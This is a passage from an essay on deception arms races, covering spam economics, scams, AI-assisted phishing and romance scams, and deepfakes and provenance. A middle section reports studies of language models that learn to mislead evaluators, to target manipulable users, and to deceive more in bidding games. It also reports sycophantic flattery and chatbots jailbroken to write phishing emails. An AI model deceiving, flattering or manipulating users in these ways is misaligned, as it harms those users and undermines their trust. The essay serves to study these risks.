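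Spammers also adapted to each new defence. When email providers began blocking known senders, spammers moved to networks of hijacked computers. When filters began examining content, spammers wrote software to vary each message slightly. They also sent more messages. The filters' success comes partly from human learning, because each person who marks a message as spam helps the filter protect others.

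Banks were harder for spammers to replace than websites. Savage (2013), a member of the Storm team, explained in slides that shutting down websites was unlikely to work, because a new one cost less than the profit it would bring. But three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the spam that advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software. To open an account at a new bank, a merchant had to appear in person, pass checks and put up money, and could also lose money that the old bank was holding back.

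*Click Trajectories*, by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, analysed the whole chain from spam email to payment. Large spam campaigns make no financial sense unless somebody buys, as *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, notes. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes the Levchenko team's proposal that banks issuing cards to Americans should refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could update a blacklist after a few test purchases, far faster than merchants could find new banks. The team called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community". It reverses the drongo's advantage, because here the deceiver can't change quickly enough.

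Visa and the owners of counterfeited brands later began acting against these merchants' accounts, according to Savage. Spam had made up 80 to 90 per cent of all email for several years, but Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013) reported signs of a fall in 2012, at about the time this action began. The timing is only weak evidence that blocking payments worked, since filters were also improving and, as the article's full title suggests, some spam may have moved elsewhere. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam still made up about 47 per cent of email in 2024.

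No study has measured how much each defence against spam contributed. Filters probably did the most to reduce the number of people deceived, since they kept most spam away from even the most credulous users of the big email services. Blocking payments disrupted the part of the business that was slowest to recover. Human scepticism helped keep sales tiny, but spam was still profitable when scepticism was the only defence.

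### Why some scams are implausible on purpose

Other scammers have to spend time on each person who replies. In the Nigerian scam, an email promises a share of a stolen fortune, and the scammer corresponds at length with anyone who replies before asking for money. These scams are so well known that mentioning Nigeria seems foolish.

Herley argued in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) that the absurd story in these scam emails helps the scammer by putting off people who would never pay. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains that the largest cost in the business is dealing with people who reply, some of whom later realise what is happening and drop out. An email that only the most credulous people answer saves the scammer from wasting time on the others.

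The following invented figures compare two emails, each sent to a million people. Every victim pays £2,000.

| | Plausible email | Absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 1,000 | 100 |
| People who eventually pay | 20 | 12 |
| Profit if each reply costs £50 to handle | −£10,000 | £19,000 |
| Profit if each reply costs £1 to handle | £39,000 | £23,900 |

When replies are expensive to handle, the plausible email finds more victims than the absurd one but loses money, while the absurd one makes a profit. Herley's argument is theoretical, and some scammers may just be bad at writing, but the argument shows why a scam that most people laugh at can still be well designed.

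The cost of handling replies also makes human learning more effective, because people who learn about a scam can protect those who don't. Suppose that ten of the twelve people who would have paid after the absurd email hear about the scam and no longer reply. The scammer then spends £4,500 handling 90 replies and earns £4,000 from two payments. He gives up, which protects the remaining two people even though they have learned nothing. Herley similarly found that as potential victims become rarer, the share of them that a scammer can profitably attack falls sharply.

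That protection disappears if handling a reply costs only £1. The scammer would then make £3,910 from the last two victims, so he would have reason to continue. He would also earn more with the plausible email, so fewer scams would be recognisable by an absurd story.

### What AI changes

AI barely changes the cost of bulk spam, which was already less than a hundredth of a cent per message. It has a larger effect on scams that used to need a person's attention, such as an email that refers to last month's order or a correspondence that lasts for weeks.

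In the phishing experiment where AI-written emails got as many clicks as those by human experts, the AI also researched the targets itself. The information it gathered was accurate and useful for 88 per cent of them. The researchers estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when there are many targets, mostly by lowering costs.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent phishing emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and 11 per cent fell for them. The chatbots could therefore produce emails that worked on a group scammers often target. Heiding and Lermen didn't compare these emails with human-written ones, so the result doesn't show that AI writes better phishing.

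AI can also take over the correspondence, the expense that made the plausible email unprofitable in the example above. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel and colleagues studied "romance baiting", in which a scammer builds a relationship online before asking for money. From interviews with people who had worked in the business, they estimated that 87 per cent of its labour was routine conversation that AI could do. In a small experiment, they had people chat with human operators and AI agents for a week. Participants trusted the AI agents more, and 46 per cent did what the AI asked, compared with 18 per cent for the human operators.

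Cheap variation would make learning less protective even if each message were no more convincing than before. In the earlier example, a woman's trust in a format falls by a fifth at each encounter. If a new format costs the deceiver as much as three successful deceptions bring in, he does best by using each format nine times, which gives him an average success rate of 48 per cent. If AI cuts the cost of a new format to a tenth, he does best by changing after every second encounter, and his success rate rises to 90 per cent even though she learns as fast as before. He would gain less if her distrust carried over to new formats.

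AI systems can also teach themselves better ways to deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents competed for contracts in 50 invented business scenarios. Each agent knew its true costs and abilities, but the client saw only what the agents said. After a session, an agent could reflect on what had happened and rewrite its own instructions.

Even before this, when the agents made a single bid with no instructions about honesty, each of the six models told at least one falsehood in at least 84 per cent of sessions. In the version that permitted deception, one round of reflection raised the win rate of the model Qwen from 12 to 56 per cent, and its deceptive claims became more frequent. Deceptive strategies also worked better than honest ones when the researchers moved the agents to new tasks.

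The client was another AI model, GPT-4o, which could not check the bids. Unlike a real client, it also had no chance to learn from hiring a contractor who couldn't do the work. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a deceiver can improve when the receiver doesn't learn. It also suggests that deceivers have an advantage, because what they learned carried over to new situations, while people who learn to spot one kind of fake often can't spot another.

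Official US fraud figures are consistent with deceivers keeping up. The Federal Trade Commission reported that Americans lost more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. The number of fraud reports stayed at about 2.6 million, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27 to 38 per cent. The FBI's *Internet Crime Report 2024* shows losses rising by a third to $16.6 billion, while complaints fell from about 880,000 to 860,000.

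Neither agency's total shows how much of this was due to AI. Both also depend on what victims choose to report. If more people reported only the frauds that cost them money, the share of reports with a loss would rise even if scams weren't succeeding more often.

By contrast, Britain's banking trade body, UK Finance, counted about 186,000 cases in 2024 in which people were tricked into sending money to a fraudster, 20 per cent fewer than in 2023. Losses fell by only 2 per cent, to £451 million, so the average loss per case rose. Public awareness may have helped, but so may the banks, which had been adding checks on payments and faced new rules on refunding victims. As with spam, it is hard to credit human learning for a fall in the number of victims when institutions are also protecting people.

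### When an AI system misleads its own user

A chatbot can mislead its users without a scammer choosing the next trick, because its training can favour misleading answers even if no one intends it to.

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. This works well when the raters can tell which answer is right, but otherwise it rewards answers that convince them, whether or not those answers are correct.

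*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how training on human feedback changes models' answers to programming problems and questions about long passages. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models' answers convinced evaluators more often but were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on the reading task and 18 per cent on the programming task. The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had limited time, though most users are also short of time.

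Human raters penalise the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss, just as predators in the North Carolina Sandhills remove the kingsnakes that are the least accurate mimics. More careful raters would remove more errors, but any that remained would be harder for an ordinary user to detect.

Training can also teach a model to single out the users who are easiest to mislead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Like the Nigerian scammer, such a model benefits from the few people who respond, but its other users never see anything suspicious, so they have no reason to warn anyone.

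Test scoring contributes to the problem as well as human approval. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know". A model that is only 20 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.2 of a mark on average if it guesses and nothing if it admits doubt. Developers who want high scores will therefore favour models that guess confidently. The paper proposes deducting marks for wrong answers, so that an uncertain model would score better by admitting doubt.

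A company that sells a chatbot has more reason than a scammer to fix deceptive outputs. A scammer can change names after one fraud, but a chatbot keeps the same name for millions of users, who can learn to distrust it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

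OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. People who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. Users' approval therefore helped cause the problem, which their public complaints later helped end.

Reputation deters deception less well when people enjoy being misled. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better, put more trust in the AI that gave them and were more willing to use it again. A company guided only by its customers' preferences would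 have little reason to make its chatbot more candid.

It also works only for errors that someone discovers. Suppose that a confident but unfounded answer pleases a user enough to be worth 1p to the company, and that a user who finds out cancels a subscription worth £10. The company loses by giving such answers if users discover more than one in a thousand of them. Users will easily discover more than that when the answer is faulty code, but perhaps not when it is career advice. Competition for users should therefore push companies to correct the first kind of error well before the second.

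## Where the process could settle

As deceivers and receivers adjust to each other, the process could end in at least three ways. Receivers might stop responding to a signal, as most passers-by now ignore car alarms. Honest and false signals might coexist, as genuine and forged banknotes do. Or receivers might rely on something harder to fake, as employers did when they began to give less weight to cover letters and more to work histories. The outcome could differ by channel, for example between bank texts and family phone calls.

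Philosophers' debate about these outcomes has mostly been about deepfake video. Both sides compare deepfakes to harmless snakes that look like coral snakes, but draw opposite conclusions.

### How fakes weaken genuine video

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He uses a definition from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event has happened than when it hasn't. The larger the ratio between those two probabilities, the more information the signal carries. For example, a coral snake's coloured bands carry a lot of information about venom if few harmless snakes have them. Each new harmless mimic lowers the ratio, even though the coral snakes haven't changed.

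Suppose voters think there is a 10 per cent chance that a politician took a bribe, or odds of 1 to 9, and then a video appears that seems to show it. If such a video is 100 times as likely to appear when the bribe happened as when it didn't, a voter multiplies the odds by 100. They become 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent. If fakes reduce that multiplier to 10, the odds become 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent.

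A small number of fakes can make video much less reliable as evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 politicians under suspicion are guilty, and that genuine videos incriminate 50 of the guilty ones. Suppose also that misleading edits and lookalikes incriminated 0.5 per cent of the 900 innocent politicians before deepfakes existed, which makes four or five false videos. If deepfakes raise that figure to 5 per cent, there are 45 false videos. The other 855 innocent politicians appear in no false videos, and the 50 genuine videos are unchanged, but a voter who can't tell genuine videos from false ones now has little better than an even chance of being right when she believes one.

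The damage also depends on how surprising the event is.

| Chance of guilt before the video | After it, if the ratio is 100 | After it, if the ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

Fakes hardly matter when voters already half expected the news, but they make a video much weaker evidence of something nobody expected. The ratio will also vary with the subject. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, compares a video of a politician using a slur, which someone might well fake, with one of a politician uttering a platitude, which few people would bother to fake. Harris adds that only relevant and convincing fakes do this kind of damage. Most deepfakes when he wrote were pornographic, and he thought they did little to weaken a filmed speech as evidence.

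He also asks whether the harm comes from fakes that exist or from people's ability to make them. He takes a position between the two, that the harm depends on how liable an environment is to contain fakes. If a banknote were very easy to copy, its appearance would be poor evidence that it was genuine, even in a week when nobody forged any. So even if deception limited itself, and people stopped faking bribe videos because nobody believed them, genuine bribe videos wouldn't regain their old value, because the fakes would return as soon as viewers started trusting such videos again.

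### Recordings and honest testimony

Recordings also affect how truthfully people speak when no video is playing. Rini (2020) points out in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* that recordings sometimes correct false statements directly. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 after a tape from his office showed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's Watergate inquiry. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official, denied harassing a reporter. After she released an audio recording, he said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, but he soon had to resign.

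Rini thinks the less visible effect is more important, which is that people have a reason to describe an event accurately when they know someone may have recorded it. Suppose a minister would gain 1 by lying about a meeting, and would lose 8 if a recording exposed him and everyone believed it, or proportionally less if fewer people did. There is a one in five chance that a recording exists. If 92 per cent of people would believe it, his expected loss from lying is about 1.5, so he tells the truth. If only 53 per cent would, the expected loss is about 0.85, so he does better by lying, even if nobody has made a fake of him.

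She predicts a series of "backstop crises", in which the public argues over whether a damning recording is genuine. She fears that after enough of them, people will trust a recording, like a painting, only as much as they trust whoever made it.

One objection is that people have been able to alter photographs for decades without destroying trust in them. Rini replies that video is more gripping than a still picture, and that AI makes it easy to support one fake with another. In the bribe example, a second independent video with a ratio of 10 would raise the chance of guilt from 53 per cent back to 92. But a second video adds almost no evidence if whoever faked the first can produce the same scene from another angle in minutes.

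Rini wrote in 2020 that within a few years of such crises, people might have little reason to trust the word of strangers. It isn't clear that this has begun. In the experiments on the liar's dividend, false claims that a video was fake largely failed, though the experiments predate today's video generators. The wider prediction is hard to test because politicians could start lying more for many other reasons.

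### Four things that keep signals honest

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that this is a serious threat, because animal signals routinely survive mimics. They argue that four mechanisms keep enough signals honest, and that photography has a version of each.

| What keeps signals honest | Among animals | In photography |
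|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver want the same thing | Nestlings beg when hungry, and their parents want to feed them | Relatives share family albums |
| The sender's body or equipment limits faking | Spiders competing for a web shake it, and the vibration depends on their weight | Polaroids are hard to alter |
| Faking costs more than honesty | Weak animals can't spare the pigments that make bright colours | Convincing edits take skill and time |
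| Others punish cheats | Rhesus monkeys harass one that finds food and doesn't call | News organisations penalise photographers who alter pictures |

Shared interests explain why most people's holiday pictures are genuine, but they are missing wherever the sender gains from deception. Atencia-Linares and Artiga mention Airbnb and eBay as places where both sides want accurate pictures, yet a host with a damp flat would probably prefer a flattering one. Physical limits protect only a small part of what people see, since few news clips come in a format as hard to alter as a Polaroid.

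The argument that convincing deepfakes are difficult and expensive to make has held up least well. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that making one required a graphics processor, editing and dubbing skills, a lot of time and plenty of high-quality footage of two people who looked alike. In January 2026, Ferrara's *The Generative AI Paradox* described people making realistic fakes from prompts, templates and ready-made services at negligible cost per item. Fallis had already argued that videos would carry less information once deepfakes became cheap and easy to make, according to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019).

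For some subjects, faking a video is now easier than recording a real one. It is easy to film a cat on a sofa, but genuine footage of a minister taking a bribe requires a camera in the room at the time, while a fake requires only a description of the scene. Faking has therefore become easier than honest recording for the surprising events where video evidence is most useful. Atencia-Linares and Artiga concede that photographs and videos could lose their force if faking became as easy as honest recording and the other mechanisms were too weak to compensate.

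Punishment still deters people with something to lose, such as a press photographer who may never work again after faking a picture. A scammer using a stolen account may risk very little, but authorities can sometimes act against the companies that connect scammers to their targets. Ferrara describes how regulators acted against the phone service that carried robocalls imitating a well-known politician's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary.

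Atencia-Linares and Artiga are also reassured by viewers' ability to spot fakes. Most people quickly recognised a 2022 deepfake in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his troops to surrender, but that video was crude. People do little better than guess when the fakes are more convincing, and research cited in the review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* found that they also overestimate their ability.

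### A stable mix

Trusting video could still make sense even if fakes outnumbered genuine videos. Atencia-Linares and Artiga imagine that most fakes show cats in funny situations, so viewers lose little by believing them. This follows correctly from the payoff rule, but viewers don't have to adopt one policy for all videos. They can trust cat videos and doubt videos of a bank manager asking for a transfer, however many harmless cat videos there are.

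Atencia-Linares and Artiga's last argument is close to the claim that deception limits itself. They expect honest and false videos to settle into a stable mix, as a mimic and the species it imitates often do, because deepfakes work only if people trust genuine video. If deepfakes destroyed that trust, they would also destroy their own usefulness.

A simple model shows what such a mix might be like. Suppose viewers can't tell genuine videos from fakes, and that they gain 1 from believing a genuine video and lose 4 from believing a fake. They should believe videos as long as fewer than 20 per cent are fake. A fake earns its maker £1,000 if its target believes it. When fewer than 20 per cent of videos are fake, viewers believe everything, so more people start faking, while above that level viewers believe nothing and fakers give up. Neither side has reason to change when exactly 20 per cent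 of videos are fake and viewers believe just often enough for the average fake to cover its cost. The table shows this balance for 1,000 videos, 800 of them genuine.

| Cost of making a fake | Share of videos viewers believe | Fakes believed, out of 200 | Genuine videos disbelieved, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 50% | 100 | 400 |
| £100 | 10% | 20 | 720 |
| £1 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | 799 |

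As faking gets cheaper, each fake succeeds less often and fewer people fall for one, so deception limits itself on both measures. But viewers also reject nearly all genuine videos. In every row, their gains from genuine videos only just offset their losses to fakes, so they would do equally well if they ignored every video. The mix in the last row is stable, but for anyone with a genuine video to show, it is hardly different from collapse. If honest people then stop posting videos, the share of fakes rises and the collapse becomes complete.

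The model leaves out several complications. Viewers who can partly recognise fakes will believe more of the genuine videos. Viewers who are slow to notice that fakes have spread will fall for more of them, and the evidence on undiscovered deceptions suggests that many people are slow. The two sides may also keep cycling around the balance without settling there, as senders and receivers did in Vieira and Fontanari's coin-toss game. Even a stable mix, meaning one that lasts, can contain a lot of deception, very little trust, or both.

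Other philosophers have similar hopes for different reasons. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the debate, Cavedon-Taylor discusses the idea that deepfakes may cause their own demise. Marco Viola and Cristina Voto, for example, argue that non-consensual pornographic deepfakes will become less harmful as people grow more sceptical of photographic images in general.

Cavedon-Taylor doubts that the harm from deepfakes will fade as people get used to them. A deepfake can attach a sexual or shameful association to someone even when viewers know it is fake, so disbelief doesn't remove the harm. He also compares deepfakes with internet trolling, which became routine and more sophisticated, though an optimist in the early days of the internet could have predicted that it would fade once everyone was used to it. Trolling now includes "swatting", in which someone falsely reports a serious crime to send armed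 police to a victim's home.

Swatting is a better comparison than trolling because it depends on deception, while much trolling can survive just by annoying people. Police know about swatting, but they can't safely ignore a report of a gunman. For the same reason, a fake emergency call from a relative may keep working long after everyone has heard of the trick.

### Trusting the source

*Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris's essay for the magazine Psyche, starts from a puzzle by the philosopher Barry Stroud. A man wakes in a locked room full of televisions. He can compare the screens, but he can't find out whether any of them shows the real world. People who watch the news are in a slightly better position because they can check some events for themselves, though nobody has time to check every clip.

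Harris's solution is to judge a video by its source. A clip is strong evidence when it comes from a reputable broadcaster but weak evidence when it comes from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks. In the bribe example, suppose a newspaper investigates all 95 videos before publishing any, and rejects nine in ten of the false ones and two in ten of the genuine ones. That leaves 40 genuine videos and four or five false ones. A reader who is no better at spotting fakes than before can then be about 90 per cent sure that any bribe video the paper publishes is genuine, compared with 53 per cent for one on an anonymous account that posts everything.

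Harris acknowledges that this kind of trust can go wrong. Some people refused to believe the Moon landing even though widely trusted broadcasters showed it live. Others trust a source so completely that they miss crude signs of manipulation. Checking videos also costs a publisher money that an account posting everything doesn't have to spend.

Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that trust in photographs has always depended on other people's conduct. We believe a press photograph because the people who take, edit and publish such pictures mostly follow rules, much as we trust a thermometer because somebody designed and maintained it properly. He also doubts that testimony needs video as its only independent check, since people can compare different witnesses' accounts.

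His best evidence is historical. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert sold pictures of killings during the Paris Commune that he had assembled from street scenes, posed actors and pasted heads. American and European newspapers routinely altered photographs by hand in the late nineteenth century, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that everybody "fakes". Around that time journalists were building a professional identity based on reporting facts, and "fake" changed from a neutral word for a technique into an insult. Press photographers followed, and although the New York Evening Graphic was still printing invented composite pictures in the 1920s, press photography gradually became something readers could mostly trust.

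The history shows that a signal can become reliable again after widespread faking, even if readers don't become experts. But the new rules worked on photographers who could be identified and who had employers and careers. They are less likely to work for clips from strangers. Habgood-Coote also argued that convincing deepfakes were hard to make because the ones he saw at the time were poor, but convincing deepfakes are no longer hard to make.

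### Call-backs, signatures and disclosure

In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with what looked like senior colleagues, then sent about $25 million to several accounts. Fraudsters had faked the meeting using publicly available video and audio. The engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. Ferrara uses the case to argue that organisations should stop treating a familiar face or voice as authorisation.

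The simplest replacement is a call-back. Before sending money, the employee rings the colleague on a number from the company directory, never one supplied in the message. This works even against a perfect fake because the employee doesn't have to judge whether the message is real. It fails if the criminal controls the colleague's phone, or if the employee is too hurried or intimidated to call. Ferrara also recommends approval procedures that require several kinds of proof and don't rely on a face or a voice. He supports these measures with reasoning and examples but doesn't show how much fraud they prevent. The Malwarebytes survey suggests that households have been slow to adopt their own version, such as a family code word.

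A video file can also carry a signed record of its origin, called provenance data. When a camera saves a video, it calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which device or organisation signed the video. If someone later changes even one frame, the code no longer matches the file. Editing software that supports the system can add its own signed note of each change. Content Credentials, the best-known standard, works roughly this way.

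A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because someone could play a deepfake on a good screen and film it with a signing camera. Ferrara also points out that platforms may strip the provenance data when they process a file, criminals can use tools that never sign anything, and many viewers have no easy way to check a signature. He concludes that provenance can raise confidence in signed videos but can't establish whether unsigned ones are real.

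An unsigned video should look more suspicious when signing is common among honest people. Suppose half of a set of videos are fake and none of the fakes is signed. If 5 per cent of the genuine videos are signed, an unsigned video has a 51 per cent chance of being fake, so the missing signature is almost meaningless. The chance rises to 95 per cent if 95 per cent of the genuine videos are signed.

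Wide adoption would therefore disadvantage honest people who can't sign their recordings. A witness's phone may be too old to sign. Someone who secretly films police violence may remove the data to avoid being identified. A tenant who sends a court her video of a collapsed ceiling may face a landlord with a lawyer and a paid expert. Ferrara warns that people without legal help, specialist tools or verified identities could suffer most as the burden of proof rises.

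Disclosure rules require AI companies and their customers to identify artificial content. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. It also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter duties for evidently artistic or satirical work. Under the Act, adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable marks.

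Rules like these can bind companies that have offices and bank accounts in Europe, but scammers who are already breaking fraud laws are unlikely to add a label. If most honest AI content carries a mark and most fraudulent content doesn't, people may assume that unmarked content is real, as some participants in the labelling experiments appeared to do. Watermarks, which are hidden in the image or sound itself, survive some processing better than separate data does, but Ferrara notes that people can remove, weaken or avoid them.

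Researchers have so far done little to measure how well any of this works outside controlled settings. In January 2026 Ferrara was still proposing basic measures for others to develop, including the share of widely seen media that carries verifiable provenance and the time a community takes to agree on whether something is authentic.

### Whether societies will discount digital evidence

Ferrara argues that as artificial content becomes common and harder to recognise, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. Courts, newsrooms and businesses would then spend more on checking, and the liar's dividend would grow.

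He supports the forecast with five groups of illustrative cases from 2023 to 2025, chosen to show different mechanisms. Several fit the forecast poorly. The employee in Hong Kong, for example, trusted a fake meeting, which is evidence of too much belief. The closest match is the rise in AI-generated receipts that people submit with false expense claims. Companies have responded by relying less on people to judge receipts by eye and more on software that compares them with other records. Honest employees may now wait longer for their money, but the companies still accept receipts.

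Other evidence shows that people discount particular kinds of message, such as calls from unknown numbers and tailored cover letters, but keep using the same phones and hiring websites.

It would usually still be rational to give digital evidence some weight. If fakes cut a video's likelihood ratio from 100 to 10, the bribe video still raises the chance of guilt from 10 to 53 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate, though not enough to convict. A viewer should ignore such a video completely only if it is as likely to appear when the event didn't happen as when it did, or if following it up would take more time or money than the answer is worth. Anonymous clips of surprising events may approach that point well before footage from a broadcaster with a reputation to protect.

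Ferrara names four trends that would support his forecast: more reliance on authenticated channels, slower corrections, higher costs of checking and more false claims that genuine evidence is fake. These are useful to measure, but they wouldn't distinguish a general loss of belief from a move to better channels. Banks that made every customer confirm payments in an app would increase both the use of authenticated channels and the cost of checking, even if customers trusted those payments more. A better test would be whether people still believe genuine recordings after a reliable source has confirmed them. If they do, trust has moved to the source; otherwise, a call-back or a signature won't help an honest sender much.
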